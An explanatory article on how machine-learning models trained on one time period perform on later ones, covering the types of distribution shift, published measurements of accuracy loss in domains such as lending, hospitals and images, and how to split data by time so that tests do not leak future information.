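# Do neural networks trained on one period work on another? Transfer under distribution shift over time, and how to test it

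## What can change between two periods, and what does it mean for a model to transfer?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as the details on a loan application, and predicts a label y, such as whether the borrower will repay. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. To train the network, developers gather past examples with known labels (the training set) and adjust the weights until the average loss on those examples is low. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

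A network can also get a low training loss by fitting quirks of the particular examples it saw. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and measure accuracy on those. The held-out score works as a forecast only if the training examples, the held-out examples and all future cases come independently from one probability distribution. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compare network designs on dated photographs and texts. They point out that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and that a model with high held-out accuracy in its own period may fail on later inputs.

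The problem is hard to avoid in lending. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that for many practical problems, perhaps most, the training examples do not come from the distribution that the classifier will face in use. In consumer credit, for example, the training data always lie in the past, and the population of borrowers may have drifted before the model is built. A published *Comment* on that article explains why the training data are already old by then. Borrowers default over an extended time, so a lender typically has to wait at least a year to learn the labels, on top of the time it takes to collect enough applications.

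A period is a stretch of time whose data we can treat as coming from a single distribution. In-period accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out data from the period it was trained on, and forward accuracy is its accuracy on data from after its training data ends. A transferred model is one trained on an earlier period and used, unchanged, on a later one.

### The parts of the distribution

Write $P_t(x, y)$ for the probability, in period t, of meeting input x together with label y. Temporal distribution shift is any difference in $P_t(x, y)$ between the period of training and the period of use. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

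$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y)$$

For the lender, the first product is how common each type of applicant is, times how likely that type is to repay or default. The second is how common repayment and default are overall, times how common each type of applicant is among those who repay or default.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same (statisticians call an input a "covariate"). For example, the lender might start to advertise online and draw younger applicants, while applicants of any given type repay as often as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats covariate shift as the natural assumption where the inputs cause the label.

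Label shift is a change in the class frequencies P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. It can change the best prediction for the same input. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a missed bill appears in the records of 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. Among borrowers with a missed bill, 25% default, so "will repay" is the better guess. If a recession raises the default rate to 30% and missed bills stay as common within each class, 56% of borrowers with a missed bill default, so "will default" becomes the better guess.

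Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the rule from input to label. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. The change can also be limited to some inputs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes a new form of fraud that changes the probability of fraud only for the transactions it affects.

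These types overlap more than their definitions suggest. Label shift generally also changes P(y|x), the rule from input to label, as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. In the missed-bill example, P(y|x) moved from 25% to 56%. Label shift is still distinct because the shift in class frequencies explains all of that change. Holzinger and Colletti add that the types rarely occur alone.

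Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on which inputs the data include. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, but the data do not include how sick anyone was. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as before. If the data included severity, the same change would be a covariate shift. A measured change in P(y|x) is therefore weak evidence on its own that anything about the underlying process has changed.

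Researchers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists conflicting definitions of nearly every term, including two from the same paper. "Concept drift" is probably the most inconsistently used. Webb and colleagues use it for any change in P(x, y), while Holzinger and Colletti use it only for a change in P(y|x), which is concept shift. Label shift is often called "prior probability shift", but Webb and colleagues list that phrase as a synonym for changes in P(y|x).

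### The course a shift takes over time

A shift can be abrupt, with the data coming from one distribution, $P_A$, up to some date and from another, $P_B$, afterwards. Webb and colleagues give a market crash as their example. In lending, the lender may cause the shift, since it can change its systems and procedures at any time.

Slower change comes in two forms. In the first, old and new cases arrive side by side while the share of new ones grows. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes this as a mixture:

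$$P_t = (1 - s(t))\,P_A + s(t)\,P_B, \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(t - t_0)/w}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the midpoint of the change and $w$ is its width, the stretch around the midpoint over which the share of new cases climbs from about 12% to about 88%. In the second form, a single distribution moves a little at each step, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call the first form, the mixture, "gradual" and the second "incremental", though other authors distinguish the two differently.

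Distributions can also return to an earlier state, as they do with the seasons. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) mentions fashion as another example. Older data are therefore not always worse. For a lender facing the December rush, last December may be a better guide than October. Recurrence can also make a test misleading, because a model checked exactly one year after training may seem not to have degraded even if it performed poorly all summer.

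### Why ageing always implies some shift

The expected loss of a model h in period t is its loss on each possible case, weighted by how probable the case is:

$$L_t(h) = \sum_{x,y} \ell(h(x), y)\,P_t(x, y)$$

$$\text{If } P_u = P_t, \text{ then } L_u(h) = \sum_{x,y} \ell(h(x), y)\,P_u(x, y) = L_t(h)$$

If a fixed model's expected loss differs between two periods, the distribution $P_t$ must have changed, because the model's weights have not. Measured accuracy can also change by chance. On 1,000 loans, a model with a true accuracy of 88% will typically score within about two points of that. The whole pipeline must also be fixed, not only the weights. If an engineer changes how the software codes a missing income, the model receives different inputs, which is a shift in P(x) even if the applicants are the same.

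One well-known study seems to contradict this. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from weather, hospitals, airlines and finance. They simulated 20,000 deployments at random dates for each of the 128 model-dataset pairs and saw quality degrade over time in 91% of the pairs. They had picked datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and they concluded that drift in the data can trigger such "AI aging" but cannot entirely explain it.

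In one comparison, a neural network started to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while a ridge regression (a simple linear model) stayed accurate on the same data. Both models faced the same shift, so we can't predict how much accuracy a given model will lose from the size of the shift alone. But the result doesn't show that models age without shift, because P(x) or P(y|x) can change even when the target series is smooth. For example, a share price can drift upward for two years without jumping and still give the model input values that were not in the training year.

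Many shifts leave a model's accuracy unchanged. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, not on whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shift in models for tabular data, examines four real datasets, one of them on credit default, where every standard shift detector distinguished old inputs from new ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). On all four, the loss of accuracy stayed below the paper's threshold for harm. The threshold was about 4.8 percentage points, so a shift classed as benign could still cause a loss that some users would mind.

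### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model uses a single input, whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed. In the training period 80% of applicants are salaried, and 95% of them repay. The other 20% are self-employed, and 40% of them repay. The model learns the best rule available, which is to predict "repay" for the salaried and "default" for the self-employed. It is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second:

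$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

The table shows this fixed model applied to four possible later periods. The last column gives the accuracy of the best rule for each period, the rule that a model trained on plenty of data from that period would find.

| Period | Self-employed share | Salaried who repay | Self-employed who repay | Old model | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 20% | 95% | 40% | 88% | 88% |
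| More self-employed applicants | 50% | 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Self-employed repay more often | 20% | 95% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Both groups repay less often | 20% | 90% | 20% | 88% | 88% |
| Fewer self-employed, who repay more often | 10% | 95% | 75% | 88% | 93% |

When only the group sizes change, accuracy falls by 10.5 points, to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775. This is pure covariate shift. The model's accuracy within each group is unchanged, but a larger share of applicants now come from the group that is hard to predict. Retraining would produce the same rule.

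When the self-employed start to repay 70% of the time, the labelling rule has changed, and the prediction "default" is now right for only 30% of them. The model's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. The loss of 6 points is smaller than before, but this time it is avoidable, because a new model would predict "repay" for everyone and score 90%.

When both groups repay less often, the rule from input to label has changed for every applicant, but accuracy stays at 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88 because the model makes more mistakes on the salaried and equally fewer on the self-employed. The overall default rate has risen from 16% to 24%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. A loss that scores predicted probabilities does reflect it. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss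 in Learning*, proved that for squared error and a sufficiently flexible class of models, P(y|x) changes between periods if and only if no single model is close to the best in all of them.

### Three claims in one word

"The model transfers" can mean that the model is still good enough for its use. The standard then comes from outside, from what the lender can afford. It can mean that the model has lost little against its own past, so that forward accuracy is close to in-period accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets up monitoring in this way, with the model's loss under its original conditions as the benchmark and an alarm for any excessive rise above it. Or it can mean that the old model is as good as a reference model, one trained on data from the new period itself. (The drift matrix and the temporal transfer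 ratio, which come later, put numbers on the last two.)

In most rows of the loan table, some of these claims hold and others fail. When more applicants are self-employed, the old model does much worse than before but still matches the best possible model. When there are fewer self-employed applicants and they repay more often, the old model does no worse than before but trails a new model by 5 points. Hinder and colleagues make the general point that the loss of a fixed model can change while the best model stays the same, and vice versa. When both groups repay less often, the old model passes both comparisons, but 10% of the loans it approves now default, up from 5%. If the interest charged only covers losses of up to 6%, the model is no longer good enough for its use.

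The disagreement also appears in real data. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) measured a model's decline against its own past performance separately from the gain from retraining on newer data. They used four English tasks whose correct answers do not depend on the date, such as finding names in tweets and judging the sentiment of product reviews. Models built on pretrained language representations did not decline on every task, but retraining on more recent data helped on all of them. A team that tracked only its own model's accuracy could therefore have concluded correctly that it was not getting worse, and still have missed an available improvement. Because their smallest dataset had too little data for a test within the training period, Agarwal and Nenkova measured decline from the first period after training, so their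 figures leave out any loss between the training period and that one.

Agarwal and Nenkova also found that most earlier studies trained models on several periods and tested them all on one late period. That design shows whether newer training data help, but not whether any model got worse, because it tests each model on only one period.

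## How much accuracy do models lose as time passes?

Published losses range from almost nothing over several years to about 80% of a model's advantage over guessing within one year. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reported an average drop of 20% across six tasks, and Vela and colleagues (2022) saw quality degrade in 91% of the model-dataset pairs they tested. Neither figure is a good guess for a new task, because of how the researchers chose their data and counted losses.

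### Six tasks chosen for their losses

Wild-Time is a benchmark, a fixed set of datasets and test rules for comparing methods. Its image tasks are to predict a student's gender from an American high-school yearbook photo and land use from a satellite image. The other tasks use hospital records to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days or die during the stay, HuffPost headlines to predict the news category, and titles of arXiv preprints to predict the subject category. For each task, Yao and colleagues trained a neural network on data from before a chosen date and tested it on data from after that date. They measured in-period accuracy on a random 10% of the examples from the training years, or 20% for the hospital tasks.

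The scores below are for ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data and ignores the dates. None of the 12 other training methods tested was consistently better.

| Task | Training years | Test years | In-period score | Forward score | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 | 18.9% |
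| FMoW-Time (satellite images) | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 | 6.9% |
| MIMIC readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 | 16.0% |
| MIMIC mortality | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 | 19.8% |
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 | 11.3% |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 | 14.6% |

All scores are percentages of correct answers except for mortality, where the score is the AUROC times 100. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 50 is guessing. (The main text of the article has FMoW-Time's training data end in 2015, but the image counts in its appendix only add up if they end in 2012.)

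The mean loss is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-period score. The abstract reports 20%, but only the yearbook and mortality tasks come close to that. The 15% is also rough, because it mixes accuracy with AUROC and because the forward mortality score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs. The test periods also differ greatly in length. The HuffPost model lost 9 points within three years, and the yearbook model lost 18 points over four decades.

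Yao and colleagues built the benchmark to test remedies for accuracy loss over time, so they included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They left out a rainfall dataset on which a model trained on earlier months scored 46.08%, against 47.56% when the training data also covered the test months. For each dataset they kept, they tried a range of split dates and used the one with the largest gap between in-period and forward accuracy.

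Some of their other choices made the losses smaller. They left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because its loss was sudden rather than gradual, and they kept only the HuffPost categories that appear in every year, so the model was never tested on a new category. The 15% therefore describes these six tasks and is neither an average nor an upper limit for tasks in general. Ageing may not account for all of it, either. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that later data can be inherently harder, and that such gaps often reflect a lag in adaptation.

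A single split date also shows only one deployment. Wild-Time therefore includes a streaming test, which imitates a team that updates its model regularly. The model receives each period's data in turn, and after each update Yao and colleagues test it on the next K periods (ten years for the yearbook photos, six for arXiv, three for HuffPost). If A(t, τ) is the accuracy on period τ of the model updated through period t, and T is the number of updates, the average score is:

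$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(t,\,t+k)$$

They also take the worst of the K scores after each update and average those. Their abstract gives the same 20% average drop for this test, so by their account regular updates did not remove the loss.

### What the 91% counts

Vela and colleagues did not select datasets for their losses, so their result looks more general. They did require each model to predict well at the start. In each simulated deployment they chose a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year of data before it, and measured the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. They then measured the error again on data from dT days later and took the ratio:

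$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the error has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. A plot for each pair of model and dataset shows the ratios against the model's age, dT, with curves for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

The 91% is about 116 of the 128 pairs, but Vela and colleagues don't state a rule for what counts as degradation. They introduce a limit of 2 only later in the article, when they estimate the probability that a model stays accurate. The 91% therefore measures how often they saw the error rise, but not how much it rose.

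The 128 pairs are also less varied than they might appear. Of the 32 datasets, 15 record flight delays at US airports and 11 record share prices, and a storm or a market swing can affect many of these at once. For share prices, the ratio can rise even when the model is no less useful to an investor. If a price doubles and the model's errors stay at 1% of the price, the MSE quadruples unless the researchers rescale the prices.

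Training models at random dates averages out the effects of particular events, but it doesn't remove steady change. If the rule linking the inputs to flight delays changes a little every month, a one-year-old model is always twelve months behind, whatever date it was trained. This is a problem for Vela and colleagues' argument that random training dates minimise the influence of drift, which they use to support their claim that drift does not fully explain ageing.

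A smooth target series does not rule out a change in P(y|x) either. The average flight delay could stay at 12 minutes while the main cause moves from storms to staff shortages, and a model that relies on the weather would then fail. The study's charts contain evidence of such shifts. For one airport and one hospital, the model's errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle although the target series showed no visible seasonal pattern.

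### The shapes of decay

The charts are more informative than the 91%. In some, the error grows gradually, no faster than a straight line, and occasionally falls again. In others, it stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. In a third group, the typical error remains acceptable but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widens. A team that deploys only one model could therefore see its error rise even while the median stays steady.

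The length of the training period also affects how a model's error changes over time. When Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its error followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks.

Charts that line models up by age can hide the effect of an event on a particular date. Suppose the models' start dates are spread evenly over four years, and the data changes abruptly two and a half years in. About a quarter of the models have passed the change by age one, and about half by age two. The 75th percentile of error therefore jumps at around one year and the median at around two, so a single event looks on the chart like growing unpredictability followed by a sudden breakdown. Some of the patterns Vela and colleagues found may have arisen this way.

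Results plotted by calendar date avoid the problem. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023), the accuracy of models trained on health records declined slightly over time and then fell sharply from October 2015, when the coding system for diagnoses changed. In the yearbook task, models did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later photos were further from the training data. Forward accuracy was 63% in the worst test year, compared with an average of 79.5%.

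*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that the loss for language models grows smoothly with the number of years between training and test text. It grows faster when the test text comes after the training text than when it comes before.

### Smaller losses on everyday photographs

In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, a 2025 conference paper, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues measured how well image models transfer between time periods. They collected 951,176 Flickr photos uploaded in five two-year periods, from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020, and sorted them into 107 classes such as cars, laptops and lions. Their main comparison used frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed. They trained a small new output layer on the encoder's features, using 200 images per class from one period, and tested it on all five.

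The largest loss between any two periods was 9.0% for a network pretrained on the standard ImageNet and 6.7% for one pretrained on a larger version. It was 7.2% for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and 5.5% for a version of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. DINOv2's average loss was 3.8%. These figures cover transfer to earlier periods as well as later ones. The figures for CLIP and DINOv2 may also understate future losses, because these models date from 2021 and 2023 and could have seen recent cars and laptops during pretraining.

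Accuracy fell more for human-made objects than for animals and plants. Laptop designs changed between 2008 and 2020, while lions looked much the same. The change was only partial even for human-made objects, since people uploaded photos of vintage cars in both periods.

When Pégeot and colleagues cut the training set from 200 to 20 images per class, DINOv2's average loss of accuracy outside its training period fell from 3.8% to 2.0%. The loss shrank because accuracy fell more on the training period (by 5.2%) than on other periods (by 3.3%), not because the model handled later photos better. A small loss can therefore mean that the model was weak even on the period it was trained on.

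### Why some hospital models age faster than others

Two studies of the same hospital database found very different losses in accuracy. In Wild-Time, the AUROC for mortality fell by 0.18. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. The largest drop among their four tasks was 0.090, for predicting sepsis, and the drop for mortality was smaller. They estimated that if 11 of 100 new patients developed sepsis, the old model would miss one more case than it did in its own period.

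The inputs probably explain much of the difference. The Wild-Time model used only diagnosis and treatment codes, while Guo and colleagues also used laboratory results and bedside measurements. US hospitals replaced the ICD-9 coding system with ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of Wild-Time's test years. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues trained yearly mortality models on this database and found that the years fell into two groups, before and after the switch. The switch coincided with lower performance even though the researchers had mapped both coding systems to shared, broader categories.

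Yao and colleagues' data split may have widened the gap. They treated each admission as a separate record and held some out at random, so the same patient could appear in both the training set and the in-period test set, which could raise the in-period score. Guo and colleagues kept one admission per patient.

Models that rely mostly on physical measurements seem to lose accuracy slowly. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, predicted deaths in 15 Hong Kong hospitals from inputs such as age, urine output and level of consciousness. They used decision-tree models, not neural networks, training a separate one on each year's data and testing them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.8516 for the model trained on 2008 data, 0.8809 for 2013, which was the highest of any year, and 0.8783 for 2017.

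Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured how quickly suicide-risk models in a group of Boston hospitals decayed on average. They compared each old model with a new one trained on data from the test year, and reported the difference as a share of the new model's AUROC above 0.5. A simple logistic model trained on all earlier years lost 5.14% after two years and 12.1% after eight. If the new model's AUROC were 0.80, the two-year-old model's would be about 0.785 and the eight-year-old model's about 0.764. On the same scale, the Hong Kong model trained on 2008 data trailed the one trained on 2017 data by 7%.

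An average like this can hide uneven decay. On patients from 2020, the logistic model scored 0.888 when its training data ran to 2019 and 0.824 when the data ran only to 2015. Xiong and colleagues name the change of coding system and the pandemic as causes of distribution shift.

At one extreme, a model that predicts which patients with depression will later develop bipolar disorder lost almost no accuracy. In *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* (2026), its C-statistic (a version of the AUROC for events over time) was 0.747 for patients from 2010–2015 and 0.741 for patients from 2016–2019. This was a statistical survival model, so the result shows that some tasks are stable, but not that a neural network would have done as well.

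At the other extreme, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) describes a model for infections that resist all available drugs. Its AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data but 0.586 (95% interval 0.468 to 0.695) on just 60 cases from 2024. Between the two periods, the share of resistant cases fell from 75.7% to 37.6%. That fall cannot explain the loss by itself, because AUROC compares a random resistant case with a random non-resistant one and so does not depend on how common each kind is. Either the cases within each class had changed or the cross-validation score was too high.

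In these examples, models lost accuracy slowly when the inputs described something physically stable and staff recorded it the same way throughout. They lost accuracy faster when hospitals changed how they recorded the inputs, or when what they described changed, as with laptops. The studies also differ in many other ways, and none varied the inputs while keeping everything else fixed.

### The loss depends on the measure

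A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same while it gets worse at the cases that matter most. In *From data to decisions* (2026), a model that predicts deaths among burn patients had 93.1% accuracy in cross-validation and 92.1% on later patients, and its AUROC fell only from 0.966 to 0.948. But the share of deaths it correctly predicted fell from 78.1% to 68.3%. The 95% interval for the later figure, 53.0% to 80.4%, includes the earlier 78.1%, so the drop could be due to chance.

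A model's predicted probabilities can also become inaccurate while it still ranks patients well. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. The model still ranked them well (AUROC 0.88), and neither its six inputs nor the frequency of thirst had changed significantly. But it overestimated risk on average, and its probabilities were too extreme. A ward that gives extra care to everyone above a fixed predicted risk would treat more patients than it intended, and checking the AUROC alone would not reveal the problem.

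## How should data be split by time so that the test is fair?

Estimating forward accuracy requires a time-ordered split, in which every training example is older than every test example. The usual method is to shuffle all the examples and hold some back at random. If a lender does this with loans from 2018 to 2023, the model learns from some of the 2023 loans and predicts others, whereas a model deployed at the end of 2022 would have had no 2023 loans to learn from. The random split therefore measures in-period accuracy for one long period.

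### Why a random split overstates forward accuracy

Datasets often contain near-duplicates. *Refnd* (2026), a paper on leakage between related items, describes models that predict how strongly short proteins act against microbes. After a random split, 1,494 of the test proteins closely resembled a training protein and 231 did not. The correlation between predicted and true strength was 0.664 for a small neural network and 0.599 for a linear model. When a different split left fewer test proteins with close relatives in the training set, the network's lead narrowed from 0.065 to 0.022, which suggests that part of its advantage came from recognising relatives of training proteins.

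In data recorded over time, neighbouring readings are nearly identical. A sensor in a water plant, for example, gives almost the same reading at 12:00:01 as at 12:00:00. Shuffling the data before splitting it can put one of these readings in the training set and the other in the test set, which inflates the test score. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial systems, the inflation is larger when neighbouring readings are more alike and when each input covers a longer stretch of readings.

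Examples can also come from the same event without looking alike. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied how long lines of program code survive before someone removes them. Decision trees ranked the lines by risk of removal, using inputs that described each line as it was on the day a programmer added it, so no input contained information from the future. With a random split by file, the models had a concordance of 0.83 (like the AUROC, this is 0.5 for guessing). With a split by commit, the batch of changes in which a programmer added the line, it was about 0.75. In a test forward in time on the same half-year, it was 0.72. One commit can change many files, so with a split by file, a model could learn how long a commit's lines survived from those in the training set and apply that to those in the test set.

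A bad split can therefore also exaggerate ageing. A researcher who took the 0.83 as in-period performance would conclude that the model lost 0.11 on later data. When each commit is kept whole on one side of the split, the loss is only about 0.03. Random held-out data still measure in-period accuracy well, but related examples, such as all of one patient's hospital admissions, have to stay on the same side.

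New words and new kinds of object add to the problem. A model trained on text up to 2018 has never seen the word "COVID", but a random split of text from 2018 to 2021 puts the word in the training set. Malicious software (malware) comes in families of related programs, and Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, pointed out that a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training set, while a deployed detector keeps meeting new families. On 129,728 Android apps, a linear detector had an F1 score of 0.91 under random splits and 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next two years. (F1 combines recall, the share of malware that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.)

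The difference is often much smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) searched a public collection of tabular datasets and found 14 with genuine timestamps, not counting currency prices. It compared tests that moved forward in time with random splits that had the same training-set sizes. Without matched sizes, forward tests look worse partly because the earliest models have little data. AUROC was 0.023 higher on average under the random splits, but only 57% of the datasets showed an increase. On 92 sets of currency prices, used as a control because past prices should be of little use for predicting future ones, the difference was −0.006.

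How much a random split inflates a score also depends on the test dates. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks, including a neural network called DeepFM. Under a random split, DeepFM had an AUROC of 0.7570. In time-ordered tests on the nearest day after training, it scored 0.7431 at one cutoff and 0.7562 at another, so no single correction to the random-split score would give both results.

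A random split can even change which model looks best. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of eight industrial datasets, including data on loan defaults and delivery times. It compared three time-ordered splits with three shuffled ones of the same sizes. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, led simple neural networks by more under the shuffled splits, possibly because it benefited from information leaking across time. The leak in the protein data favoured the neural network, so we can't assume that a random split is fair between models.

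### A design that imitates deployment

A sound approach is to pick a date, treat it as today, and give the model only what was available on that date. Take a lender that needs a full year to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a cutoff of 1 January 2023:

| Loans made | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | Training | Every label is complete by the cutoff |
| In 2022 | None | Some labels are still open at the cutoff |
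| In 2023 | Test | The model would have scored these applicants |

In general, if c is the cutoff and d is the time it takes for a label to arrive, a training example with date $t_i$ and a test example with date $t_j$ must satisfy:

$$t_i + d \le c, \qquad t_j \ge c$$

Some of the 2022 borrowers have already defaulted, but if the lender adds only them, the training set will contain too many defaults. If it also adds the others as "repaid", the set will contain too few. The lender can leave out the whole year or use a survival model, which counts each loan for as long as the lender has observed it. Leaving data out can remove much of the training set. In Gurov's data, a model that classified lines by whether they last a year would have to be trained without the 41% of lines observed for less than a year.

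A gap can also be needed when each input covers a stretch of time. If a model reads the last 24 hours of sensor data, its first inputs in the test period overlap with its last training inputs and are easier than the rest. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks, recommends extra separation between the two periods in such cases.

When examples run for a long time, splitting them by start date or by end date can give different tests. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only trials that had ended. The most recently started trials in its data were all short, because longer trials from the same years were still running. The researchers therefore sorted by completion date, which made the training and test trials more alike. But a test trial may then have started years before the cutoff, before the model could have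 existed, so this split doesn't test predictions for new trials. That would require sorting by start date and ending the test period early enough for the long trials to finish.

The inputs need dates too, because they can leak information from after the prediction date. A lender's database may show an applicant's missed bills up to today, including those after the loan. *bioLeak* gives the example of a patient's inputs that include a later laboratory result. Some leaks are less obvious. One of Gurov's inputs was how rare a line's text is across all the projects. A count over the whole dataset would include code written later, so the prediction models used the value from the day the line first appeared.

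The same rule applies to averages and scales used to prepare the data. Roth found that computing them on all the data, test examples included, changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. But those experiments used random splits, where the training and test averages are nearly equal anyway. If incomes rise by 10% between the periods, an average that includes the test period contains information about the shift. (A pretrained model may also have seen the test period during pretraining, which no split of the researchers' own data can prevent.)

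Some overlap between training and test data is legitimate. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) examines models that predict how far posts or papers will spread. Its time-ordered test keeps items that also appear in the training data, because an item spreading in March may still be spreading in April. Similarly, a lender already has data on its returning customers, so a test that excluded them would be harder than the real task.

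A rolling-origin test repeats training and testing at several cutoffs, much as Wild-Time's streaming test does. Gurov used five cutoffs between July 2022 and July 2024 and tested each model on the six months after its cutoff. Concordance for line removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were deleting code. For small local edits, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.76. With a single cutoff, Gurov could have found line removal either fairly predictable or close to guesswork.

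The training window in such a test can either grow from a fixed start date or slide forward at a fixed length. If it grows, later models have more data and may improve over the years for that reason alone. Reporting every result is also better than reporting an average with a standard error, because the models share much of their training data and their errors are related. Ordinary cross-validation has the same problem. Roth found that its intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 55% of the time.

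### Three constraints from malware research

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints for testing malware detectors. Researchers still use them. For example, *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) applied all three to Android apps from 2014–2018 and 2021–2023.

Every training app must be older than every test app. This rule covers the dates of the apps but not the dates of their labels. Antivirus programs take about a year to settle on a verdict, so the label of an app from December 2014 may rest on verdicts from 2015. A study that trains on 2014 and tests from January 2015 can therefore follow the rule and still use labels that nobody had at the cutoff. A fair split also needs a gap between the training and test periods to allow for late labels.

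**All classes in a test window should come from the same period.** Researchers often collect malware from one source and harmless apps from another, with different dates. A detector can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use a recently added Android function. A lender's model would have the same problem if its defaulted loans came from an old archive and its repaid loans from last year.

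Mismatched dates do not always raise the score. The linear detector in the original study had an F1 of 0.77 with mismatched dates and 0.58 with a correct split. But in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the same type of detector had an F1 of 0.30 with mismatched dates and 0.47 with a correct split.

**The class ratio in the test matches real use.** Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless apps. The table shows its results on two sets of 1,000 apps.

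| | 10% malware | 90% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 |
| False alarms | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80/125 = 64% | 720/725 = 99.3% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 81.5% |

Precision rises from 64% to 99.3% because the second set has few harmless apps left to cause false alarms. If π is the share of malware, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

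$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Accuracy instead falls in this example as the share of malware rises, because the detector is wrong more often on malware than on harmless apps. The change in F1 is just as large in real data. Kan and colleagues trained a neural network on a set with 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.84 when 90% were.

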